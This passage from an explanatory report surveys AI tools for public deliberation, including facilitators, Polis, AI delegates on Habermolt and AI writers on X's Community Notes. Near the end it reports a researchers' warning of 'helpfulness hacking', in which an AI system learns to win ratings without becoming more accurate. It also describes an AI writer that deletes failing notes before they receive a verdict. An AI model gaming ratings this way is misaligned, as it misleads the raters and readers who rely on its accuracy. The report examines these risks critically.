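Private writing prevents a confident speaker from dominating, and people still read their opponents' views in the drafts. The follow-up also treats live discussion as a separate task that human moderators or other AI systems could handle alongside the mediator. But the measurements are still missing, and they matter more for a hospital than for strangers online because its doctors and managers have to keep working together after the decision. Li and colleagues' design avoids the problem by leaving the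 conversation to people.

### Guiding a live discussion

An AI facilitator joins the conversation and can give everyone a turn, keep the group to the agenda, suggest calmer wording, or ask about something nobody has mentioned. Platforms such as Frankly and the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform already automate turn-taking and timed agendas, which don't require a language model.

The trials that Enríquez and colleagues review support using AI for particular facilitation tasks. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, a language model suggested rewordings to people arguing about politics. The suggestions improved mutual understanding without shifting anyone's policy views, which is a good result for a facilitator meant to be neutral. In a 2025 test on the participation platform adhocracy+, a tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation, and users did not feel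 less autonomous. Neither trial tested a facilitator that runs a whole meeting. Enríquez and colleagues say the evidence shows that components work in carefully designed settings, not that they work reliably in general use.

Researchers have also paid less attention to some of a facilitator's most important jobs. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, sorted 171 articles on AI in online discussion by the ideal each served. They found that 115 dealt with rationality, for example by mapping arguments, while few dealt with equal participation or with whether people respond to one another. They collected the articles in mid-2022, so the balance may have changed since.

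A facilitator's manner may matter too. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports an experiment that put AI systems into teams as ordinary members without revealing that they were AI. The discussion scores below are in standard deviations from the average.

| Team | Creative task | Ethics task |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0.12 | −0.35 |
| Two people and a supportive AI | 0.71 | 0.31 |
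| Two people and a contrarian AI | −0.74 | −0.47 |

The supportive AI was associated with better discussion scores in both tasks. The contrarian AI was associated with much worse scores in the creative task, but the small difference in the ethics task could be due to chance. These systems were teammates, so a facilitator might have different effects. A ward team about to settle on a diagnosis of pneumonia too early also needs someone to object, and a hospital that chose its facilitator by discussion scores alone might end up with one that never objects.

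### Whether people will take part

The participants in these experiments had already signed up, but in real consultations people can stay away, and some do so because of the AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults chosen to represent the German population. Each read descriptions of six tasks from an online deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three to AI and three to people.

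When a person did the task, 47.4 percent of responses showed willingness to take part, compared with 40.0 percent when AI did it, a loss of about one potential volunteer in six. The share that expected a good deliberation fell from 56.9 to 47.5 percent. Among the 761 respondents who at least once showed no interest in an AI-run format, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with people.

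The respondents never used an AI facilitator, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. The survey is still compatible with the Habermas Machine results, because people may like a statement written by an AI once they have read it but not want to join a process run by one.

People who saw more risk in AI were more reluctant to take part, and those who saw more benefit were less reluctant, while general attitudes to technology made no difference. An AI-run consultation could therefore attract too many people who like AI, and a fair procedure would not correct for the absence of those who never came. A hospital can offer the same consultation with a human facilitator and compare who signs up for each. If it hid the AI to avoid the drop in interest, staff who found out later would have good reason to reject the result.

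### Choosing between the three tools

The choice depends mainly on what is going wrong in the group.

| Tool | Good fit | Poor fit | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection aid | Members disagree and are going to talk anyway | Members already agree | Whether decisions improve |
| Facilitator | A few people dominate, or useful facts go unmentioned | A trusted chair already handles this well | How it performs when it runs a whole meeting |
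| Statement writer | The group needs a shared text or cannot meet at one time | Members need to rebuild trust in one another | Whether relationships improve, and how it compares with professional mediators |

For a question with a checkable answer, such as how many patients will use the night clinic next month, private forecasts combined by a rule are a better first choice than any of the three, because they are cheaper and easier to score.

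For the decision about the clinic's future, the reflection aid is the safest place to start. The experiment found the largest gain where people disagreed, as the staff do, and the AI is not involved once they begin to talk. Anyone who doesn't want to use a chatbot can write answers to the same questions, although this did not improve discussion in the experiment. If two senior doctors then take up most of the meeting, the hospital could add an AI facilitator that only manages turns and asks quieter members what they know. The hospital needs a statement writer only if the group has to produce a text. In that case, staff should see several drafts, record what they still disagree about, and vote on the final version themselves.

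Good results for each of the three tools alone don't guarantee that they will work well in sequence. A hospital that tries the sequence should also run some groups in which a person asks the reflection questions, chairs the meeting and writes the statement in the same amount of time.

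## Extending deliberation to thousands of people

A hospital can discuss its night clinic with a dozen staff around a table, but it can't do the same with the 40,000 residents who might use it. The political scientist James Fishkin describes the difficulty as a trilemma between mass participation, good deliberation and equality (each person's voice counting the same). As Tessler and colleagues explain, common formats achieve two of these goals but fall short on the third. A referendum can include everyone and count them equally, but people may vote without thinking much about the question. An online forum is open to all and has room for argument, but organised groups can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives a sample of the public an equal voice and time to study and discuss a question, but leaves out nearly everyone else.

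The trilemma is hard to escape because human attention is limited. If 1,000 residents each wrote 100 words about the clinic, one person would need about seven hours to read it all. Few people give nearly that much time. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 online consultations and found that the median participant's first visit lasted about four minutes. Only 8.5 percent of participants were recorded as returning, though poor login tracking may have missed some. Designers have tried to work within this limit by asking people for quick votes, using AI to condense what they write, and having AI systems deliberate in their place.

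### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis is open-source software that replaces discussion threads with votes on short statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works:

1. The organiser poses an open question and usually writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
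3. The software builds a vote matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass, and fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes.
4. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combination of statements on which people differ most, and then the next most important one. These two dimensions give each person a position on a map.
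5. A clustering algorithm sorts people who are close together on the map into two to five groups.
6. The software picks out the statements that distinguish each group and those that all groups tend to support.

To find statements with support across groups, Polis estimates each group's rate of agreement as (agrees + 1)/(votes + 2) and multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 give a statement with no votes a neutral 0.5 and keep one or two early votes from counting as unanimity.

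Suppose Polis has sorted 38 residents into groups of 20 and 18. A statement that the hospital should publish the clinic's attendance figures gets 18 of 20 votes in the larger group and 14 of 18 in the smaller one, so it scores (19/22) × (15/20) = 0.65. A statement that the clinic must open every night gets 20 of 20 and 4 of 18, so it scores (21/22) × (5/20) = 0.24. This second statement has a majority, with 24 of 38 votes, but most of the smaller group rejects it.

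The score protects minorities by giving them something close to a veto. *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, explains that one small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, even if everyone else supports it. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with an estimated 75 percent agreement in every group scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five.

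The number of groups Polis finds is not very stable. When Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, he got a different number in 42 of them. Polis starts each calculation from its previous result, so earlier states of the conversation can affect the final grouping. Neither number is necessarily right, so an organiser shouldn't announce that "the public falls into three camps" on this evidence. The clustering step also always produces at least two groups, even when people mostly agree.

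Participants see only some of the statements, and the software and the organiser both influence which ones. Under Polis's standard formula, a statement with ten agree votes is 121 times as likely to appear next as one with ten disagree votes, if the two are otherwise equally informative. A bug gave all statements equal chances between March 2025 and July 2026. In conversations with long lists, the median participant voted on 15 percent of the statements. When the list was short enough to finish, the median participant voted on 93 percent, and people cast slightly more votes in the same time. But organisers usually keep a list short by holding back participants' statements, which gives organisers more control over the agenda.

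### What Polis changed in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is vTaiwan, a consultation process launched in 2014. Hsiao, Lin and colleagues write in *vTaiwan* that the process aims to bring citizens and government to "rough consensus" on national issues and to draft digital legislation. In 2015 its organisers used Polis to ask how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 people took part and that 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderation, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

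The participants split into supporters and opponents of Uber, but both groups wanted fair regulation and insurance for drivers. The map of their votes was only a rough guide to their disagreements, because its two dimensions captured 28 percent of the variation.

The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting that August, according to Shareable. Uber, government ministries and taxi organisations attended, and Uber made some commitments. In a transcript published by archive.tw (2015), a transport official says he came to listen as well as to state the government's position.

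Participants agreed that drivers need insurance, but the consultation did not settle the harder question of who may carry passengers for money. In December 2016 a legislative committee approved fines of up to NT$25 million (about US$786,000) for illegal taxi services such as Uber (Taipei Times, 2016). In 2019 the transport ministry proposed a rule separating car rental from taxi services, and an editorial in Taipei Times (2019) argued that its unstated purpose was to exclude Uber. Uber, which had an obvious interest, complained in *Service Continues* that the ministry had left drivers and platforms out of the consultation on this rule.

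vTaiwan had more success with other issues. Apolitical credits it with helping to end a six-year stalemate over online alcohol sales within a few months. The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* counts 26 pieces of national legislation and more than 200,000 participants, but these totals don't show how much public input changed each law. In the same article, Jason Hsu, a former legislator who co-created vTaiwan, said the platform had not been used for a major decision since 2018. He said legislators didn't take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations.

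Recent activity is much smaller. For a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, 104 people voted online and 44 attended a workshop, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). A case study quoted in the Japanese-language note *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) describes vTaiwan as run entirely by volunteers, without direct government support. Turnout may have fallen because vTaiwan lost influence, but AI regulation may also have attracted fewer people than the taxi dispute did.

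More places have adopted the software than have connected it to lawmaking. Gelauff's list of users includes a Hawaiian economic recovery project in 2025, the UK Department for Education in 2025–26 and a national Finnish service that moved to its own version of the method in 2026. His data cover votes and statements, but not the decisions that followed. Berman, Lin and Griffin (2025) conclude in *The Missing Half of Open Government* that other countries, especially in the West, have seldom reproduced Taiwan's achievements.

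### Connecting a large consultation to a small assembly

People can vote on statements without giving reasons or answering objections. *Conversation Networks* (2025) therefore treats facilitated conversations and voting as equally vital to vTaiwan. Discussion before the vote produces better statements, and discussion afterwards turns points of agreement into practical recommendations.

Austria's national climate assembly used a similar combination in 2022. Its members met over six weekends while more than 5,000 people took part in five Polis conversations that fed into their work. This eases the trilemma because thousands of people can raise concerns and a small group has time to think them through. Polis participants still have less influence than the assembly members, who decide what to do with those concerns.

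Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also help inside the assembly by answering factual questions from balanced, vetted material or drafting statements for a human facilitator to edit. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) describes two tools that connect a meeting to people outside the main discussion. BCause turns a transcript into a map of arguments that others can continue online, and DemocraticReflection collects an audience's reactions during a live event and feeds them back to the speakers.

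### Summarising what thousands of people write

A language model can read the long answers that Polis leaves out. The Habermas Machine does this for groups of about five, and Tessler and colleagues propose extending it in stages. They would divide 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, write a statement of common ground for each table, combine the statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Each resident could compare their table's statement with their own answer, which is much easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

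The stages could also leave out the views of a sizeable minority. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 residents work shifts and can only visit the clinic at night, and that one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement omits concerns that only one person raised, the need for night opening is lost in the first round, even though these 100 people could fill ten tables. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a statement a model writes to win the widest endorsement may be short and bland, and that a summary of 1,000 opinions may include views nobody expressed.

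Detecting invented views and detecting omissions require different tests. To detect invented views, an organiser can require a link from each claim in the summary to the responses behind it, and have people check a sample of the links. These links won't reveal what is missing. To find omissions, checkers can take a sample of the original responses, with extra responses from small groups, and look for each one in the summary. In a trial run, they can also plant a known number of responses with an unusual view and see whether the summary includes it. AI can help with the checking. In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others, cited by Tessler and colleagues, AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. An AI critic will help less if it tends to miss the same things as the summariser.

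An organiser can also publish several statements instead of one. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) points to generative social choice, a theory by Fish, Gölz and colleagues that guarantees that a set of AI-written statements represents participants proportionally. Suppose five statements must represent 100 residents, with each statement standing for 20 people. The AI system looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible, assigns it to the 20 who like it most, and repeats this with the remaining 80.

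No 20 residents could then all rate the same missing statement at 4 out of 5 or higher while each rates their assigned statement below 4. The same holds for any other rating. Twenty shift workers with a common demand therefore can't all end up with statements they dislike. A group of 12 doesn't have this guarantee. The proof also assumes that the AI system finds the best statements and predicts people's ratings correctly. Related methods have some experimental support. In a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), which Gelauff describes, a representative sample felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis.

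### Sending an AI delegate

On Habermolt, a public website that Low and colleagues built, an AI delegate deliberates on each user's behalf, so people don't have to be present. The delegate interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it joins open discussions for which its notes seem sufficient and writes an opinion. Delegates can also propose joint statements, and they rank all the proposals to choose a winner by the Schulze method. Users can edit anything their delegate has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

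By May 2026 the site had 159 delegates, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that delegates often fall back on the language model's default responses.

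Of 91 people whose delegates had submitted opinions through the site's own system, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but anyone who never looked at the opinions could not know whether they needed correcting. Delegation saves people time in discussion, but they have to spend some of that time checking what their delegates submit. Changing a delegate's notes also affects only its future opinions.

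The joint statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues had two AI judges compare ten methods of writing them, using opinions from ten discussions. Habermolt's own method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. A model simply told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but its statements were less representative.

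A deeper objection is that a delegated opinion is not participation. Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds through an exchange of reasons, but on Habermolt that exchange is mostly between delegates. A resident who sends one to discuss the night clinic may never learn why shift workers depend on it. Defenders can reply that people already delegate to elected politicians, and that a delegate can speak in discussions its user would otherwise have missed. This defence is reasonable when the user gives instructions and reviews the result, much as with a proxy at a shareholders' meeting, but weak when nobody has read what the delegate wrote. An organiser should at least report separately how many opinions people wrote themselves, how many they approved, and how many they never saw.

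### Simulating the people affected

In KITA AI, simulated stakeholders debate a policy problem without any user taking part. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) designed it around needs that United Nations staff and partners had expressed. A language model first proposes people the problem affects, each with a background and a set of values. For the night clinic, these might include a shift worker, a taxi driver and the hospital's accountant. In the debate, each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. The software works out which proposals withstand the objections and reports how each fares under several value systems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It also reports any disagreements that remain.

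The system can rerun a past policy debate using only web pages from before the decision, but Mayoral-Macau and colleagues don't report how often it gets the outcome right. They say policymakers should not treat the results as a consultation with the population.

Evidence from a similar approach supports that warning. Jang and colleagues gave 640 simulated Koreans questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from the real ones by 29 percentage points on average. In 49 of 110 comparisons between groups, the simulation correctly showed which group favoured a policy more. Simulated answers also varied much less within groups. Two simulated people of the same sex, age band, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for real people.

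They then recreated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, using 498 agents based on the survey records of real respondents. Among real panelists who had an opinion, support for resuming rose from 57.0 to 59.2 percent. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent depending on the model, but after discussion a majority favored stopping in all six models. A government relying on the simulation would have expected the opposite of what the panel concluded. The agents had far less information than the real panel, which met for three days and heard from experts, so a richer simulation might do better.

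Simulated debate may still help organisers find arguments they have overlooked. Jang and colleagues consider this promising but could not test it, because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons. A hospital could use KITA AI to draft opening statements for a Polis conversation, because residents can reject bad statements or add missing ones.

### Choices for a public body

Before choosing software, a public body needs to decide what it will do with the results. vTaiwan's early invitations explained how the answers would inform policy, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023). A hospital could promise to adopt any affordable proposal that wins support in every group, or to publish its reasons for refusing. It should make this promise before it knows which proposals it will have to answer.

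The choice of tool depends on what the hospital needs to learn. Polis suits questions with many possible answers, such as what residents want from night-time care, but suits yes-or-no questions poorly. AI summaries are more useful when the hospital needs to understand people's reasons, provided someone tests the summaries. If closing the clinic would mean trading one group's safety against another's, a small assembly that has read the public's contributions is better placed to recommend a decision. Habermolt's results so far do not justify counting unreviewed delegates as residents.

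Low turnout is the easiest sign of failure to see, but a large number of participants can hide it. Two thousand people would be a high turnout for most consultations, but they are only 5 percent of the clinic's 40,000 potential users and might include almost no shift workers. Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that vTaiwan's demanding process favoured educated people who were comfortable with technology. Plain language could help. Sharoff describes a project for older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities, which found that at least 92 percent of sentences in European Parliament and UN documents needed simplifying. The hospital can also phone some of the people who did not respond and ask them the same questions to find out whether their views differ.

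When a summary hides disagreement, the problem is harder to notice because the result looks like success. If residents have argued for weeks and the summary says that everyone values accessible care, the hospital should reread the original responses and ask people on each side whether the summary includes their main point. It should also publish the statements people disagreed on, along with those they agreed on.

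A consultation can have high turnout and an accurate summary and still make no difference. Civic organisations in De Liddo and colleagues' workshops said that showing the effect on policy was one of their main difficulties. A simple test is to ask the hospital, six months later, to name something it changed because of the consultation, or to name a popular proposal it rejected and explain why. If it can do neither, residents have good reason to ignore the next invitation.

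## Correcting misleading claims in public: Community Notes with AI writers

A rumour that a hospital has closed its night clinic can reach most of a town before anybody organises a consultation. Community Notes, a program on the social network X, tries to correct misleading claims where they appear. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. Everyone sees a note under the post if raters with different views find it helpful. The program began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Meta has since adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok and YouTube have tried similar features.

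Since 2025, AI systems have written notes alongside people. Only people rate the notes, and an algorithm that anyone can inspect uses the ratings to decide which ones to show. Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on the program at X, proposed this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025). They argue mainly that people's trust in the notes depends much more on who rates them than on who writes them.

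### How the algorithm decides

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best predict all these ratings with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The rater intercept measures how generous a rater usually is. The two factors place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, and a rater tends to like notes on her own side of it. The algorithm infers this scale from which raters agreed in the past, without data on anyone's party, and on X the scale closely matches left and right. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.

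Suppose the overall mean and the rater intercepts are all zero, and every rater has a factor of either +0.8 or −0.8. Two notes compete:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note intercept | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Note factor | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Predicted rating from the positive side | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Predicted rating from the negative side | 0.37 | −0.57 |
| Average if 80 percent of raters are on the positive side | 0.50 | 0.58 |
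| Average if the sides are equal | 0.45 | 0.15 |

(A prediction can fall below zero because the formula adds up its terms.) Note B has the higher average rating because its supporters outnumber its opponents four to one. If the two sides were equal in size, the factors would cancel out and each note's average would equal its intercept. The intercept therefore estimates the average rating a balanced audience would give, even when the real audience is lopsided. Along with some other checks, X's main rule requires an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between -0.5 and 0.5. Note A meets both of these conditions and note B meets neither.

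The algorithm also penalises large values, and penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes support to shared viewpoint whenever it can. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. If a note has k ratings that average r after subtracting the effects of generosity and viewpoint, its intercept is r × k/(k + 8.97). A note with an average of 0.6 scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40.

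This stops a handful of friends from pushing a note through, but it also delays some good notes. It also means that a mildly favourable rating can lower a note's score, because it raises the number of ratings by more than the support.

### How AI writers earn their quotas

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), explains how X admits AI writers. A new writer first submits test notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95 percent must have working links, and at least 98 percent must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model also predicts whether people will find each note helpful, based on whether it addresses the claim without adding opinion. At least 30 percent of the notes must score above the lowest-scoring fifth of notes that X has shown publicly, and no more than 30 percent may score as low as the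 lowest-scoring twentieth. None of these tests checks whether a note is true, which X leaves to the raters.

Of 65 accounts that began this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating and 19 were still active in mid-2026. Their daily quotas depend mainly on a hit rate:

hit rate = (shown − rejected) / (shown + rejected + undecided)

A note is "shown" if it passes the algorithm, "rejected" if it gets a clear negative verdict, and "undecided" if it still needs more ratings or agreement. Suppose that X has shown 15 of a writer's last 100 notes and rejected 3, with 82 undecided. The writer's hit rate is the number shown minus the number rejected, divided by the total, which is 12 percent and allows 110 notes a day. If X then rejects 2 of the undecided notes, the hit rate drops to 10 percent and the quota to 50. A rate of 20 percent gives the maximum quota of 500. X uses the rate over the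 last 14 days instead if that is higher, limits sudden increases, and cuts the quota to five a day or fewer after a run of rejections.

The formula discourages spam, but it also affects which claims AI writers take on. An accurate note on a highly disputed claim may get hundreds of ratings and still not persuade raters on both sides. It then counts as undecided and lowers the writer's hit rate. An operator who wants a large quota therefore has an incentive to choose claims that left and right can easily agree are false.

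### The platform's own writer

X's own Community Writer is the biggest AI writer. It fetches posts that users have questioned and predicts which ones could earn a successful note. Two versions of the company's Grok model then research each post and draft up to three notes each. Other models reject drafts that seem weakly sourced or repeat past mistakes. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which X showed about 3,600.

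Miller and colleagues report that this system wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes that month and 52 percent of those shown, while using 22 percent of the ratings. They work for the company that runs both the platform and the AI writer, but the share of shown notes is not in much doubt because the program's data are public. In *Briefing*, DiResta (2026) and colleagues at the news site Indicator put that share at 55 percent for September.

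The low use of ratings is harder to interpret. Deleting a failing note early saves volunteers' time but doesn't improve the remaining notes. Miller and colleagues report that 42 percent of posts with a shown note had no note proposed by a human. They infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but some of those posts may not have interested any human writer.

They also say that AI writers helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. Like the Connecticut speeding figures, this is a before-and-after comparison. Laprevotte notes that in late 2025 X also introduced a second scoring model that publishes notes after fewer ratings, which may account for part of the rise.

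### Why the success rates point in opposite directions

Outside researchers have compared human and AI notes using the public data. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analyses 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies a newer kind of note that people and AI revise together, but also gives figures for human-written and AI-written notes.

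| Study | Posts compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | Any | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | Any | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Only posts the AI wrote about | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The human success rate doubles in the last row, and this seems to be mostly because the posts are different. People can write notes on any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see, and many of their notes flag cryptocurrency spam. AI writers get only posts that users have already questioned, which tend to attract more raters and are more likely to be misleading. The first two comparisons are therefore biased in favour of AI.

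The conditions of Li and Bakker's comparison favoured human writers over their AI writer. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while people could write at once. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66 percent of the human notes came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

Li and Bakker tried two ways around this problem. First, they looked at individual ratings instead of final results. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, and left-leaning raters did much the same. Among right-leaning raters, the advantage was only about 0.01. Second, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The AI notes would also have passed slightly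 more often, but that difference could be due to chance. When one person rated both kinds of note on the same post, 71 percent of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54 percent of the rest.

This is good evidence that raters liked one AI writer's notes slightly better than human ones, but that writer was built on small models that are now a year old, and the result may not apply to every AI writer. Gong and Wu describe AI writers as a group in *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026), which Li and Bakker recommend for that purpose.

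R Street measures success only among notes that received a final verdict. Of these, 88.8 percent of AI notes and 68.5 percent of human notes succeeded. This excludes about four fifths of the AI notes, which had no verdict. A writer that deletes failing notes before the verdict, as the Community Writer does, would also score better on this measure.

Both studies found that AI notes are sometimes unnecessary or miss the point of a post. Li and Bakker found that, on posts with both an AI note and a human note, critical raters called the AI note unnecessary 37 percent of the time and the human note 26 percent. R Street describes an AI note that correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, when the post was about what people had discussed there. Other AI notes fact-checked jokes.

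### Notes that people and AI revise together

People should be able to fix that kind of mistake, and X has let them try since February 2026 through Collaborative Notes. When an experienced writer requests a note, Grok drafts it. Contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to write a new version. De and colleagues studied 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts.

The suggestions helped, with final versions scoring higher than first drafts and notes that went through more revisions improving more. Grok adopted 38 percent of suggestions that criticised its sources, the highest rate for any type, but only 1 percent of those that made value judgements. X replaces low-scoring versions more readily, so some of the improvement may only reflect unusually low scores returning to normal.

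Even so, X showed only 1.8 percent of collaborative notes. The median collaborative note had 5 raters, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Each new version needs new ratings, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward, using people who rated both versions to estimate how the other raters' views would change. This seems worth trying before concluding that joint writing doesn't work, especially since 77 percent of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note.

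### Notes that nobody sees

About nine in ten proposed notes never appear on X, some only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that missed only the 0.40 threshold and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in this group, 69 percent received no more ratings from qualified raters after the third day.

Laprevotte proposes publishing notes by precedent. For each side, the algorithm would measure support, opposition, the number of raters and the number of strongly partisan raters. It would publish a note if its evidence was at least as strong on all eight measures as that of several notes X has already shown. The note would also need a minimum amount of support and would have to still qualify after one more harsh rating. It would not be published if any rejected note had evidence as strong or stronger.

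In a replay of 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 75 percent of the notes that X showed, plus 35,945 that X did not. A representative sample of raters judged these extra notes about as helpful as the notes that only X published. But a replay can't show how people would behave under the new rule, and some would try to exploit it.

Other notes have plenty of ratings but stay hidden because the two sides disagree. During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, a rumour spread that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Contributors wrote 60 notes on posts about it, and 51 of them debunked the claim, as DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. X showed none of the 60. Nearly all had enough ratings but no consensus, so a faster AI writer or a lower bar on the number of ratings would have made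 little difference. Before the November midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard checked X posts with false claims about the elections and found that 93.1 percent had no note, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Defenders of the consensus rule can answer that people believe the notes that appear because of it. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* reports that people across the political spectrum seem to trust these notes, often including people a note has corrected. AI writers may also be better at wording notes that both sides accept. R Street found that X showed 15.8 percent of AI-written notes on politics and 5.7 percent of human-written ones, though the choice of posts probably explains part of that gap too.

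The defence is reasonable for claims that people interpret differently. It is weaker for a false statement about when polling stations close, because the official closing time doesn't depend on whether both parties agree. A platform could show the official answer to such questions directly and keep the consensus rule for everything else. It should also tell readers that a post without a note may still be false.

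### Tired volunteers

AI can write unlimited notes, but people have to rate them, and Li, De and colleagues warned that raters could be overloaded. X addresses this with the quota and by having the Community Writer withdraw weak notes. R Street calculates that AI notes used 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. The gap is partly because human notes arrive earlier and collect more ratings whether or not they succeed. Some of the time AI notes save is lost on notes that raters consider unnecessary. Raters gave AI notes that label 277,282 times in seven months, which R Street estimates took about 6,900 hours.

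Human writers may also give up. Indicator reported in 2025 that 63 percent of people who began writing notes in the first half of 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44 percent of those who began in the second half of 2024. AI writers can't have caused that decline because they had not yet been introduced, but they could make it worse. People whose first note barely passed the threshold were 5 percent more likely to write another than people whose first note barely failed. If AI notes take up raters' time, fewer newcomers will have their first note published.

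The numbers so far are reassuring. People wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout R Street's study, even as AI writers went from 93 notes a month to more than 8,000. In June 2026, 41 percent of the posts with a shown note had a successful note only from people. But the total could stay stable even if fewer people were each writing more, so X should also track how many newcomers stay.

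### One writer for half the notes

Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote just over half of all visible notes in May 2026. Most observers assumed that hobbyists and researchers ran them. By October it was clear that six accounts belonged to X, and that these six wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes. DiResta points out in *Briefing* that the program was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from X, which now writes most of the corrections.

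Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer obeys the same quotas as everyone else, uses only the public interface, and has published its code. Human raters still approve every note. Outsiders can still be at a disadvantage because of X's scale, since X can afford to write tens of thousands of drafts and searches its own posts for free. But DiResta found that about 9 percent of the notes from X's accounts succeeded once she counted the deleted ones, which is no better than other leading bots.

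DiResta also runs an AI writer, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). She would have to pay for access to posts on X. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her bot often can't use what an election official has published until a journalist repeats it.

Raters protect readers from bad notes, but they can only approve notes that someone has written. If one system writes half of the shown notes, the misleading posts it misses may go uncorrected. The Community Writer drops posts that seem unlikely to earn a successful note. In its largest feed, it kept only 17 percent of posts, and its coverage of posts on which people had written a successful note fell from 73 to 56 percent. X could reduce this risk by giving small operators free access to the same search tools and reserving part of the raters' attention for those operators'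 notes.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Raters can agree on something false, as the hospital's doctors and managers did when neither group had seen the attendance figures. Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", where an AI system learns to win good ratings and becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate. X has now trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people found helpful in the past, so the warning applies directly to that model.

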